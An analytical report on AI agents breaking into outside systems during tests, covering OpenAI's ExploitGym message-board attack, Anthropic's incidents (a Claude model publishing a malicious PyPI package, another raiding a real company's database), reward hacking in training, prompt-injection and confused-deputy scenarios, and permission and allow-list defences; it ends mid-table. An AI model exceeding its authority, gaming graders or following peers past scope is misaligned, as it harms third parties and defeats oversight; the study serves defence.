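In a stronger version of the insider argument, the agent's own goals may be wrong. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that learns a subtly mistaken version of its employer's aims in training, passes every check, and goes wrong only in conditions the checks did not cover. According to the survey, no test before deployment can detect such an agent. But this is true by definition, because any agent that a test would catch is excluded, so it is not evidence that such agents exist. By contrast, MegaCorp's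 agents misbehaved during a test, two of them after objecting, and anyone at Irregular could see this in the transcripts.

Companies can act on the weaker version of this view without settling the question of goals. Pistillo and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to real use, but they still recommend testing each agent in the conditions where it will work and monitoring it continuously afterwards. Irregular advises companies to assume that an agent will use whatever tools and data it has in ways they did not expect. Lahav would start with identities and permissions, so that a company knows which agents it has and what each can access. He considers this insufficient once agents work with one another, because most monitoring software was not built to follow what passes between them.

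## The view that test conditions and missing safeguards explain the intrusions

AI developers acknowledge that their agents broke into other organisations' systems, but question how much this reveals about agents doing ordinary work. In the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the developers had given the agents hacking exercises and switched off filters that customers normally get. An agent that compiles supplier reports has no instructions to attack anything, and its model usually has those filters on.

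Some people outside the two companies agree. In IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*, Gabe Goodhart, the company's chief architect of AI foundations, complains that much of the press coverage overlooked how unusual the conditions were. His colleague Bri Kopecki blames AI "not having the right groundwork and rules set into place", a mistake businesses can also make.

### OpenAI's "rare and unexpected confluence of events"

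OpenAI attributes the July attack to three conditions that happened to coincide. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their own assignments. Agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to join the message board. Some also had budgets far beyond those in OpenAI's products, so a customer's agent would normally reach its limit much sooner.

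OpenAI also says that the test lacked some safeguards. Its products include standing instructions telling the model to stay within bounds, and it offers customers an automatic reviewer for risky actions, but the test used neither. According to OpenAI's summary, the monitors that read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents did not cover these tests either.

The events of May count partly against this view. The agent that attacked the package server did so because it could not fetch its spreadsheet's documents. It had no hacking assignment, and it acted four days before the first note appeared on the message board. It also ran without production safeguards, so the case does not disprove the claim that safeguards matter, but it shows that an agent can attempt an intrusion without a hacking task or encouragement from other agents. OpenAI itself calls the July attack a "warning shot"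 as well as an outlier.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records for agents that had reached the internet during tests meant to run offline. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs and three models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a flag. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests, and neither company knew.

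The models therefore had a false description of their surroundings, and they could reach a real company without breaking out of anything. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* includes a correction on this point.

Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the runs. It had trouble with its assigned target and came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It broke in, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its reasoning in every run shows that it recognised the company as real. Recognising this did not make it stop in any run, and in two runs it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

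A human contestant would be very unlikely to mistake what Mythos 5 did for part of the game. The model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software, and fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that checks new packages for malware, and the model used credentials leaked by that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way to the view that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the computers was in 2026. It also spent a long time looking for an email address and a phone number to register an account, and briefly tried to get money to pay for the number.

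The research model could not reach its target either, and searched online for alternatives until it broke into one company's application. It stopped when it determined that the machine was unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic found this encouraging because the newest of the three models had behaved best, but warned against drawing firm conclusions from three separate incidents.

When Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July, the two it reached had not detected the activity, although the earliest incidents dated from April. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within about an hour, but the security company whose credentials had leaked did not know that anyone had used them. The lack of reports from ordinary firms is therefore weak evidence that agents are not entering their systems.

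In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this view, the fault lay mainly in how people set up and ran the tests, and much less in the models' values. Meta's experience partly fits this view. IBM reports that a misconfigured test gave one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw in an outside service. Irregular was running that evaluation too. A testing firm's mistakes can explain how the models reached the internet, but not why they continued after seeing signs that their targets were real.

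### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic gave up its July interpretation within six weeks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said that the incidents were not only operational failures. On 9 September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. Anthropic still thinks that a properly sealed test would have prevented the incidents, but it now also finds two faults in the models. These are biased reasoning, which means interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, which means being willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

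Anthropic's researchers took the results that Mythos 5 had received from its tools during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be likely signs of a real system, whereas the model's reasoning during the incident had identified about 1 per cent as such. The researchers then edited what the model saw and reran it from points in the original record. Stronger signs of a real internet made it more likely to say that the internet might be real, but hardly changed what it did. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

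Opus 4.7 had made a different mistake, which concerned permission. It treated the company as real throughout, and further proof of this had no effect in the reruns. In the unedited reruns, it acted against the company about 69 per cent of the time. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to about 23 per cent, most of it harmless reading, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

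The reruns also weakened the most reassuring part of the July account, that the research model had recognised a real company and stopped. In reruns from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. Anthropic concludes that the original outcome may have been lucky.

In these experiments, Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to grade the results and to imitate the systems the agents attacked. Its staff could not check every grade, so the comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

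Anthropic's first search had also missed some records, which contained a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to give up, then tried seven more times, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the run going. Between these attempts, it broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information.

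This incident supports the developers' original view more than any other, since a working exit would probably have prevented the harm. Anthropic's tests on the research model also support this view. When given a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used the command every time within four turns of finding that its target had gone. Still, a model that tried to quit and could not went on to attack a stranger's computer, and it never considered in its recorded reasoning whether it had permission.

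### What OpenAI compared

OpenAI's best evidence for the importance of safeguards is an experiment it ran after the July attack. It built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises systems outside its assignment while taking ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the short, generic instructions it uses to test research models with the harness and standing instructions of one of its products. The product's setup could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold.

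The agents had hacking tasks in both conditions, so safer tasks cannot explain the drop. This supports OpenAI's position, because it suggests that the software and instructions around a model can make a very large difference even when the tasks involve hacking.

OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, however, and gives neither the number of runs nor the starting rate. Its technical report names ChatGPT's harness in one place and that of Codex, its coding agent, in another. Because the harness and the instructions changed together, the experiments do not show which of them lowered the rate. OpenAI writes that the rate "can drop" by this much, so the figure may be its best result rather than an average.

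OpenAI does not name the model it used either. By 25 July it had stopped running the prototype behind most of the July attack, and it told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers could not query the prototype. The comparison may therefore have left out that prototype, and it did not cover office work.

Even at face value, a 100-fold drop does not mean that intrusions stop, because the number left depends on the starting rate and the number of runs. With an invented starting rate of one intrusion in 10,000 runs, and 50 million runs a month across all deployers, 50 intrusions a month would remain (50,000,000 × 1/10,000 ÷ 100). At the same reduced rate, a single company with 10,000 runs a month would have about one intrusion every eight years. A developer and a deployer could therefore reasonably judge the same safeguard differently.

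### From the test to the office

A company that builds its own agent also writes its own harness and instructions, so it does not automatically get the benefit that OpenAI measured. Its setup may be closer to OpenAI's bare research prompt than to ChatGPT, or even worse if its instructions are as insistent as those at Irregular's fictional MegaCorp.

If the wording of the instructions explains most of the drop, deployers could easily copy that wording. Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5 give some reason for caution. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. However, these reruns began from records in which the model was already well into its attack, and an instruction given from the start might work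 better.

The developers' filters should carry over more easily, because they come with the model whoever writes the harness. Anthropic found that its filters would have stopped the three July incidents. The opening instructions, which announced a hacking exercise, triggered them, but they also flagged more than 40 per cent of turns when given only the model's actions. Such a filter would have less evidence against an office agent that logs in with a password found in a shared folder, since logging in looks much the same whoever owns the password.

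Some organisations also work without the filters, since Anthropic gives certain partners access to Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards off, partly for defensive security work. An open internet connection can also be intentional. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access.

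Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. In its own follow-up tests, however, some models behaved this way without a hacking assignment. Anthropic gave models simulated tasks in software engineering, data engineering and systems administration that they could not finish without probing or breaking the limits of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in about 60 per cent of runs, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 15 per cent, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Because the tests deliberately used tasks with no permitted solution, these rates are far higher than a deployer should expect in normal work.

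Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies whose products are in question. Their work should not be dismissed, because they have published findings against their own interest, notably Anthropic's September reversal, but they decide what to examine and when to publish. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story, says OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites until Reuters reported it. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so no outsider has confirmed the 100-fold figure. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an extendable eight-week investigation and gave METR access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 cases across the major developers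 in which agents acted against their users' intentions, which suggests the July attack was unusual more for its scale than for the type of behaviour.

An agent deployed in a business can also be wrong about its situation. Suppose that the invented manufacturer tells its finance agent that it is working in a practice copy of the ledger, but a wrong setting connects the agent to the live one. The agent might delete real entries because it believes they are dummies. Signs that the entries were real would help only if the agent took them seriously, and Mythos 5 explained away similar signs for hours.

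Opus 4.7's mistake may be more common in offices, because it can happen without a simulation. The model assumed that it was allowed to attack a system because it could reach it and the name looked right. An office agent could just as easily assume that it may use any folder it can open. When Anthropic's researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had authorised it to enter a real company's system, it conceded every time that nobody had. It could work this out, but it had almost never considered the question unprompted.

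Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open by accident, but a description becomes false and may lead the agent to misread everything that follows. Partners must also state which systems are in scope and confirm beforehand that the task is solvable. Anthropic wrote these rules for hacking tests, but a finance department could adopt the first two with little effort. Confirming that a task is solvable would be harder, since the department cannot know each month whether someone has moved a file.

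## The view that permissions decide how much harm an agent can do

People who put permissions first start from the fact that an agent can do what its instructions forbid, however carefully the deployer words them. A deployer cannot see why an agent acts as it does. Anthropic had full transcripts and the models themselves, yet in July it misjudged what those models believed, so a company that only rents a model has little chance of working this out. But the company does choose which systems the agent's account can open. An account without access to payroll cannot open payroll, whether the agent is confused, reckless or obeying a stranger.

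The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". *Before the Tool Call* (2026) goes further, describing the gap between what agents can do and what they should do as "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem", where alignment means giving a model the right aims.

### Executable actions and authorised ones

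Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, express the idea as a subtraction. An executable action is one that the agent can technically carry out, and an authorised action is one that the deployer has said it may take. The unsafe set contains every executable action that the deployer has not authorised:

unsafe set = executable actions − authorised actions

Suppose the invented manufacturer's finance agent has an account that can read and write in nine systems, so it can take 18 kinds of action. The supplier report needs four of them: reading invoices, reading the ledger, reading contracts and writing to the report folder. If the deployer authorises only those four, the other 14 are unsafe.

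Now the legal department tells the agent in writing to stop reading contracts. The authorised set shrinks to three actions and the unsafe set grows to 15, but the agent can still perform all 18. If the IT department instead blocks the account from the contracts database, only 16 actions remain executable, and 13 of them are unsafe. The written instruction changes which actions count as violations, but only blocking access reduces what the agent can do. A commentary in SC Media similarly distinguishes a prompt that forbids internet access, which is an instruction, from a network that makes access impossible, which is a control.

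Instructions affect which of its available actions an agent takes. A firm instruction stopped Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's reruns, and in simulated workplaces Ying and colleagues cut violations from 62 per cent of runs to none by restoring written limits that had dropped out of the agents' working notes. But the deployer still relies on the agent to obey its instructions. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes an incident in an open-source harness that let an agent save its own methods for reuse. The agent found a way round the rules of its task environment, used it despite an explicit instruction not to, and saved it. The harness then refined the saved version. This is one reported case, not a controlled test, but it shows how a breach of an instruction can become routine.

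Sometimes nobody has defined which actions an agent is authorised to take. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the prompt that wrongly told Anthropic's models they were offline also set no limits on where they could look for the flag.

Business instructions have similar gaps. On a strict reading, opening the old copy of the rebate file is in the unsafe set because nobody authorised the finance agent to do so, even though its account can read the folder. Yet no manager can list every permissible action for an open-ended job. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) puts specifying authority first in its list of open questions.

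Li and Zhao nevertheless make the strongest case for this view. They argue that developers cannot train safe action into a model. A model can learn to recognise harmful text because the text is harmful whoever asked for it, but a command to delete a user's account looks the same whether or not the user had the right to order it. The harm depends on whether the action exceeds the authority that somebody granted, which the model never sees. They cite a test in which a model trained to reject injected instructions carried out such deletions in 78 per cent of attacks, although the version without that training refused.

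Their conclusion is too strong. A deployer can write the granted authority into the agent's instructions, and some models act on it, as Opus 4.7 did. But the model cannot verify what it reads, and a false claim of authority looks much like a true one. Li and Zhao therefore want a separate program to hold the list of what the agent may do and check each proposed action against it. The program could then permit the action, narrow it or pass it to a person.

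### What an agent's access includes

A system's attack surface is the set of points where someone can enter or misuse it. An agent's attack surface includes everything it can access, which may be far more than its deployer has listed.

The most obvious permissions are those of the service account. The national agencies give the examples of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Agents tend to use such broad access.

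*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on email, online retail and file requests that either a narrow tool or a broad one could satisfy. The broad tools were easier to call, since a tool that acts on a whole account does not need a folder name. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the best combined score, still chose too broad a set of working instructions for more than a third of requests. In a second test, it picked tools beyond the smallest sufficient set 47 per cent of the time.

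The study's headline failure rate, over 85 per cent of requests even for this model, overstates the problem because it also counts answers in which the model chose too little access. The models only had to name tools, and nobody told them to prefer the narrowest. Still, a deployer who supplies a broad tool for emergencies should expect the agent to use it for routine work too.

Credentials extend the surface further. If several agents share a key that never expires, anyone who steals it can act as any of them. OpenAI's shared credential also let agents that were meant to work alone exchange messages. Anyone who can read a file containing a password gains the access of the password's owner, as Irregular's backup agent demonstrated. An agent with a general-purpose tool such as a shell can then use the password without a dedicated login tool.

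Some services also pass requests on to other systems, as OpenAI's package server did. To know what an agent can reach, a deployer also has to know what each of those systems can reach.

Software from other companies adds weaknesses that the deployer did not create and may not be able to see. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company connects an outside supplier's scheduling component to its customer support agent without checking the component's privileges. An attacker who compromises the component can use account-management functions, because the system approved the access once at start-up and never checked it again. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

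An incident in October 2026 illustrates the same weakness. The start-up Cathedral used agents to test Anthropic's security through a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* calls the testing authorised. The agents were doing what Cathedral had set them to do, although the headline of TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* could suggest otherwise. The case therefore does not show that a company's own agent will exceed its task.

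It does show how much a supplier's software can expose. Cathedral spent several days trying to get in through Anthropic's own software, without success. Its agents then got in through business applications made by other companies, and reached salary information, meeting transcripts and Slack messages. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told TechRadar that an organisation's security maturity is capped by the weakest vendor it integrates with.

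Anthropic reported that the testers did not get its source code or model weights (the files that make up a trained model). This might be because Anthropic keeps them separate from its business systems, or because Cathedral held back. Inc. Russia reports that Cathedral said it kept its access to data to a minimum, while Anthropic complains that the firm did not disclose everything it had done.

Other agents are also part of the attack surface. If one agent accepts whatever another tells it, an attacker who controls the second can influence the first without access to its account. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of agent security, *From Thinker to Society*, that fixing flaws in single agents does not remove the risks that arise between them.

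### The same harm from outside

An agent with too much access can do the same damage whether it acts on its own initiative or an outsider directs it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, identify five ways in which risk enters an agent's work:

- a malicious user gives it orders;
- it reads hostile content from outside;
- somebody has tampered with one of its tools;
- somebody has planted false information in its memory;
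- it goes wrong by itself, with no attacker.

In tests of twelve models, agents that caused no harm had often failed to notice the attack. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that an agent will recognise the next attempt. Limiting access works against all five routes, because none of them lets an agent use a permission it does not have unless it also finds a flaw or somebody else's credential.

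Prompt injection covers the first two routes, because an attacker can hide an instruction in a document or, as a malicious user, type it directly. For example, an invoice sent to the manufacturer might contain a sentence telling any AI system that reads it to include other suppliers' prices in its reply. The finance agent must read invoices to do its job, and its model receives the deployer's instructions and the invoice as text in the same input. That format doesn't reliably mark which text is an instruction and which is data.

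An agent that follows the hidden sentence becomes a confused deputy, a privileged program tricked into misusing its authority. The agent can open the contracts database, which the supplier cannot. This happens to the agencies' purchasing agent when a criminal compromises a minor tool in its workflow and sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs show a trusted account doing its usual work, which delays detection.

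An agent can also be misused through an ordinary request. In another scenario, an employee outside the IT department asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to delete files, so it applies the patch and deletes the logs. The system checked the agent's permissions but not whether the employee was allowed to order the deletion. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) makes the general point that the same database query may be a legitimate stock check or unauthorised access, depending on who initiated it.

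In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested live agents for weaknesses of this kind. They gave each agent an email account, storage, access to the chat service Discord and an unrestricted shell. Each agent had an owner who was supposed to be in charge. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

One researcher with no authority over an agent claimed to be short of time and asked it for a list of recent emails. The agent sent him 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the messages themselves, it sent the text of nine more unrelated emails.

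Another agent managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted private details about a fictional owner. It refused a direct request for the social security number in one of the emails, but when asked to forward the whole email, it sent the number along with bank and medical details. The agent had reacted to the wording of the first request and missed that the second would reveal the same number. A mail tool that returned only the requester's own correspondence would have prevented both leaks, however the agent interpreted the requests.

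The researchers also describe five cases in which the agents did not give in, including one where an agent refused to help forge an email and another where an agent recognised that an instruction broadcast to several agents breached policy. They looked for examples of failure and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. Because nearly every agent had very wide access, the study shows what can happen without limits on access, but not how much such limits would help.

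### Counting the finance agent's reach

To illustrate the effect of limits, suppose the manufacturer runs 40 systems. Its finance agent uses a service account that the department created years ago for several scripts, and the account has access to nine systems. The supplier report requires four of them: the invoice store, the ledger, the contracts database and the report folder. The other five are the purchasing system, the customer records, the finance mailbox, the payroll folder and an IT department file share.

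An old script in the IT file share contains an administrator's password that opens 16 systems. The service account could already open three of them (the ledger, the purchasing system and the customer records), so the password adds 13 to the account's nine. An agent that finds and uses it can reach 22 of the company's systems, more than half of the total.

Suppose the IT department gives the agent its own account, which can read from three of the four systems it needs and write only to the report folder. Its credential expires after two hours. The agent can no longer open the IT file share, but somebody may have pasted the same password into a note in the invoice store. If the agent finds the note, it can reach the 16 systems the password opens as well as its own 4, which makes 19 in total because only the ledger is on both lists. A separate account alone therefore gives little protection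 against a stolen password.

The department therefore also adds an outbound allow-list, a list of the addresses the agent's machine may connect to. The network blocks all other connections. Only the four systems are on the list, so the agent cannot reach the other 15, even with the administrator's password.

| Arrangement | Systems reached without the password | Systems reached with it |
|---|---|---|
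| Old shared account, open network | 9 | 22 |
| Separate short-lived account, open network | 4 | 19 |
| Separate short-lived account, outbound allow-list | 4 | 4 |

The separate account is still worth having, because without it the agent could write to all four systems, though it needs to write to only one for the report. The agent's allow-list does not apply to other computers, so an outsider who stole the old credential could use it from one of them to reach nine systems until somebody changed the key. A thief with the new credential could reach four systems for at most two hours.

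In the earlier count of actions, the new arrangement leaves four executable actions and four authorised ones, so the unsafe set is empty, but only because the count is coarse. "Reading invoices" includes invoices unrelated to the report, and a hidden sentence in one of them could still cause the agent to copy confidential prices into the report folder. If the agent used the administrator's password on the ledger, it could also change entries in it, although the number of systems would still be four.

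How well an allow-list limits an agent also depends on what the listed systems will do. If the ledger server passes requests on to six other systems, the agent can reach those six as well. The national agencies warn that an incomplete or outdated allow-list may let agents use resources and commands that nobody meant them to have, so somebody has to maintain the list.

### The cost in usefulness

Narrow permissions remove some of the ways an agent can deal with unexpected problems. When the finance agent finds one supplier listed under two names, the explanation may be in the purchasing system, which the agent can no longer open. The agent must then leave the question in its report or wait for a colleague to answer it. If this happens every month, somebody will probably restore the old access.

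Tighter limits also lead to more refusals. At the rate Chen and colleagues found in their blocked programming tasks, 100 more blocked runs would produce about four requests for something plainly off limits. If refusals provoke intrusions, least privilege could increase the number of attempts while reducing what each could achieve. A deployer that restricts access would also need to give the agent an easy way to ask for it.

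Permissions that rule out a small action but allow a drastic one can be worse than either broad or narrow permissions. In one case that Shapira and colleagues describe, an agent agreed to keep a stranger's secret and then to delete the email that mentioned it. It had no tool for deleting a single email, but it did have a shell, and after the stranger approved a drastic solution, it wiped its own email setup. Its owner had to reinstall the mail system by hand, and the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. A tool for deleting single emails, or a much more restricted shell, would have prevented the damage.

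One answer is to vary permissions during the work. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 200 papers, traces many kinds of attack to permissions that stay fixed while the agent's trustworthiness changes. The finance agent, for example, could have wide access until it opens a document from outside the company, then lose the right to send messages. The SC Media commentary also recommends human approval for consequential steps such as exporting sensitive data. But approval takes time, and a manager who receives 50 requests a day may stop reading them.

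Deployers can also measure how much authority a task requires. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) scores each action from 0 to 1 on six scales:

- changing data;
- running code;
- reaching outside the environment;
- reading secrets;
- affecting a wide area;
- leaving lasting changes.

The excess on each scale is the amount by which the agent's highest score exceeds the level that reviewers judged sufficient for the task. If the supplier report needs 0.2 for breadth and the agent's broadest action scores 0.7, the excess is 0.5. Blocked attempts count too, because good access control can prevent all the harm from a badly behaved agent, and the deployer would still want to know about the behaviour before giving that agent more access. But somebody must first judge how much authority each task needs, which is the difficulty that Li and Zhao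 raised.

### Harm from permitted actions in combination

Checking permissions one at a time can miss harm that comes from using several together. The finance agent is allowed to read confidential contract terms and to write to a report folder that 200 employees can open. If it copied the terms into a report in that folder, it would disclose them to those employees without exceeding its permissions.

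In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on an openly available model a task concerning the user's consent to disclosures, in which steps that each passed their own check could together break the policy. The agent took such steps in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each step with the user's intention made no measurable difference, whereas a guard that checked the steps in combination stopped every violation. This supports the permissions view, provided that somebody has foreseen the combination and written a rule for it.

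They also prove that some violations are beyond the reach of any such guard. Their example is an assistant that arranges a meeting and may tell others when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose that on two occasions the request and the free slots are identical, and the assistant offers different times because one of the busy slots is a confidential interview. The choice of times then depends on information that the assistant had no right to use. The rule it has broken concerns any two runs, A and B:

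if request(A) = request(B) and free slots(A) = free slots(B), then offer(A) = offer(B)

A single run always agrees with itself, so it can never break this rule. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore cannot flag anything, however capable it is. Nine language models acting as judges approved almost all the individual actions, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. None of the six existing guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

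The proof concerns monitors that judge actions, and limiting what the agent can read avoids the problem. If the calendar shows the assistant only when someone is free or busy, the assistant's offers cannot depend on the reasons. But the finance agent needs the contracts to write its report, so permissions can only partly protect the company, which also depends on the model's conduct. Pandey and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every type of violation they tried, and they credit the model's own behaviour because no monitor had caught anything.

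### Flaws that no permission list contains

A permission list records what the deployer meant to allow, but the executable set includes everything the software actually allows, including through flaws. No deployer can therefore calculate its unsafe set exactly. Even the maker of OpenAI's package server, for example, did not know about the server's flaws. If a company's allow-list contained a server with such a flaw, the figure of four systems would be wrong without anyone there knowing.

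Defenders of the permissions view reply that a deployer should have several independent layers of defence, so that an intrusion succeeds only if all of them fail. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) recommends keeping an agent's planning separate from its actions, so that something else can check, delay or block an unsafe decision before it takes effect. Credentials, network rules and each server's access controls can provide further layers.

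If each of three layers has a one in ten chance of containing a usable flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three do is one in 1,000. But layers often share a weakness. For example, if the administrator's password in the manufacturer's old script also opens the system that manages the allow-list, an agent that can reach that system could add any address to the list. One password would then defeat two layers, and the risk would be much closer to that of a single layer.

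Repeated attempts also make an agent more likely to get through. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of getting past a layer on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999^1000). If it had to beat three independent layers in the same attempt, its chance over 1,000 attempts would be about one in a million. But if it can keep what it gains from each success and move on to the next layer, with 1,000 attempts at each, its chance of beating all three is about 25 per cent (0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63).

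Layers of defence therefore protect a company far better when an agent cannot keep access it gained in an earlier attempt. Credentials that expire within hours help, as does wiping machines after each task. A server that many agents can write to helps them keep that access, as happened with the keys left on OpenAI's package server.

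## Whether an infeasible task causes the intrusion

An agent keeps attacking a layer of defence only while it has not found another way to finish its job. This may be why infeasible tasks appear in so many of the known cases, such as the May spreadsheet with its unreachable documents and the target that Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off. If infeasible tasks cause intrusions, deployers could prevent most intrusions by assigning only tasks that agents can complete. But infeasible tasks may only reveal a tendency the model already has, by keeping the agent working until the tendency shows. In that case, an agent with a feasible task might also break in, though less often.

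### The 198 unsolved tasks

ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the July attack, contains 898 tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22 per cent, in many attempts at OpenAI. Yet these tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

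Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, in which nobody could attack the target program through the vulnerability named in the instructions. The test's makers had not intended any tasks to be impossible. OpenAI's 198 tasks differ slightly, because some may be possible but very hard.

The figure of 47 partly reflects time, because agents stop once they solve their task and otherwise go on exploring. OpenAI found that agents given more time or more reasoning effort were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the board. If an agent has a small, constant chance each hour of trying something forbidden, it will do so more often on an impossible task, even if the impossibility doesn't change its inclinations. *The Troy Moment* (2026), a study of agents on impossible tasks, treats persistence after the legitimate route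 has run out as a central precursor of cheating.

An impossible task was not enough by itself, either. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000 and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had an unsolved task. The 1,200 agents on the board could then have been at most 27 per cent of those 4,400, so most agents with unsolved tasks never joined the board.

Agents also influenced one another, although the spreadsheet agent in May had acted alone. One agent that knew the attack was out of scope reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues report that no agent alerted a person and only a handful considered it. One of these noted that it had no user to notify.

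### How training could teach the workaround

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts. This makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the rewarded attempts. If the grader checks only the final result, a forbidden workaround earns the same reward as an honest solution.

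In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site so that its "updated" time read noon on 22 April 2025. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings and found that its browser ran with administrator rights. It used these to take control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward.

An invented example shows how quickly such rewards could change a model. Suppose that an agent with a blocked task reports the block 99 times in 100 and tries a workaround once. The grader rewards only the workaround, and each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded choice:

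odds of a workaround after n rounds = (1 ÷ 99) × 2ⁿ

After seven rounds the odds are 128 to 99, so the agent tries a workaround about 56 per cent of the time. If the grader gave an honest report the same reward, the odds would stay at 1 to 99. Real training is less regular, but the example shows why infeasible tasks matter so much. Only a workaround earns a reward on an infeasible task, whereas on a feasible task the intended solution also earns one, so a workaround has an advantage only when it is easier.

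Agents can also learn shortcuts on other tasks. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and studying the outputs. The agent found a way into the place where the copy was stored and submitted the original code, which also earned a reward. OpenAI does not describe this task as impossible.

On this account, infeasible tasks in training create a tendency that can later appear on tasks of any kind. OpenAI's evidence is consistent with this but not conclusive. Out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the prototype that led the July attack, and some of the prototype's training took place while the improvised message board and internet route of May and June were available. But the model was also changing in other ways, and a more capable model may find more openings. OpenAI reports no comparison with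 a model trained without the infeasible tasks. It says it tries to repair them, but that unstable infrastructure and small configuration mistakes make it hard to guarantee that every task is solvable as intended.

Anthropic's follow-up tests are better evidence that the tendency comes from the model. All three Claude models faced tasks with no permitted solution, but the share of runs in which they tried to cross the sandbox boundary ranged from zero to about 60 per cent between models, a difference that the impossibility of the tasks cannot explain.

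### When a permitted route stays open

Ying and colleagues tested whether agents exceed their authority when no attacker is present and a permitted course of action remains available. Their test environment, FORGE-BENCH, simulates 16 kinds of work, including sorting a mailbox, refunding customers and repairing a production system. They varied three conditions:

- pressure, such as a release deadline;
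- lost constraints, meaning that the agent could no longer see what the deployer had forbidden;
- opportunity, meaning a tool that could carry out the forbidden action.

In ordinary use, a model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the harness may replace the earlier history of a long run with a summary. A summary that records the goal and the progress so far can seem complete but omit a prohibition. FORGE-BENCH imitates this by giving the agent such a summary partway through the task.

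The main experiment tested five models on six kinds of work under all eight combinations of the conditions, with five runs of each, for a total of 1,200 runs. Ying and colleagues counted a run as a loss of control only if an unauthorised action took effect in the simulated system.

| Constraints | Forbidden action available | Runs with loss of control |
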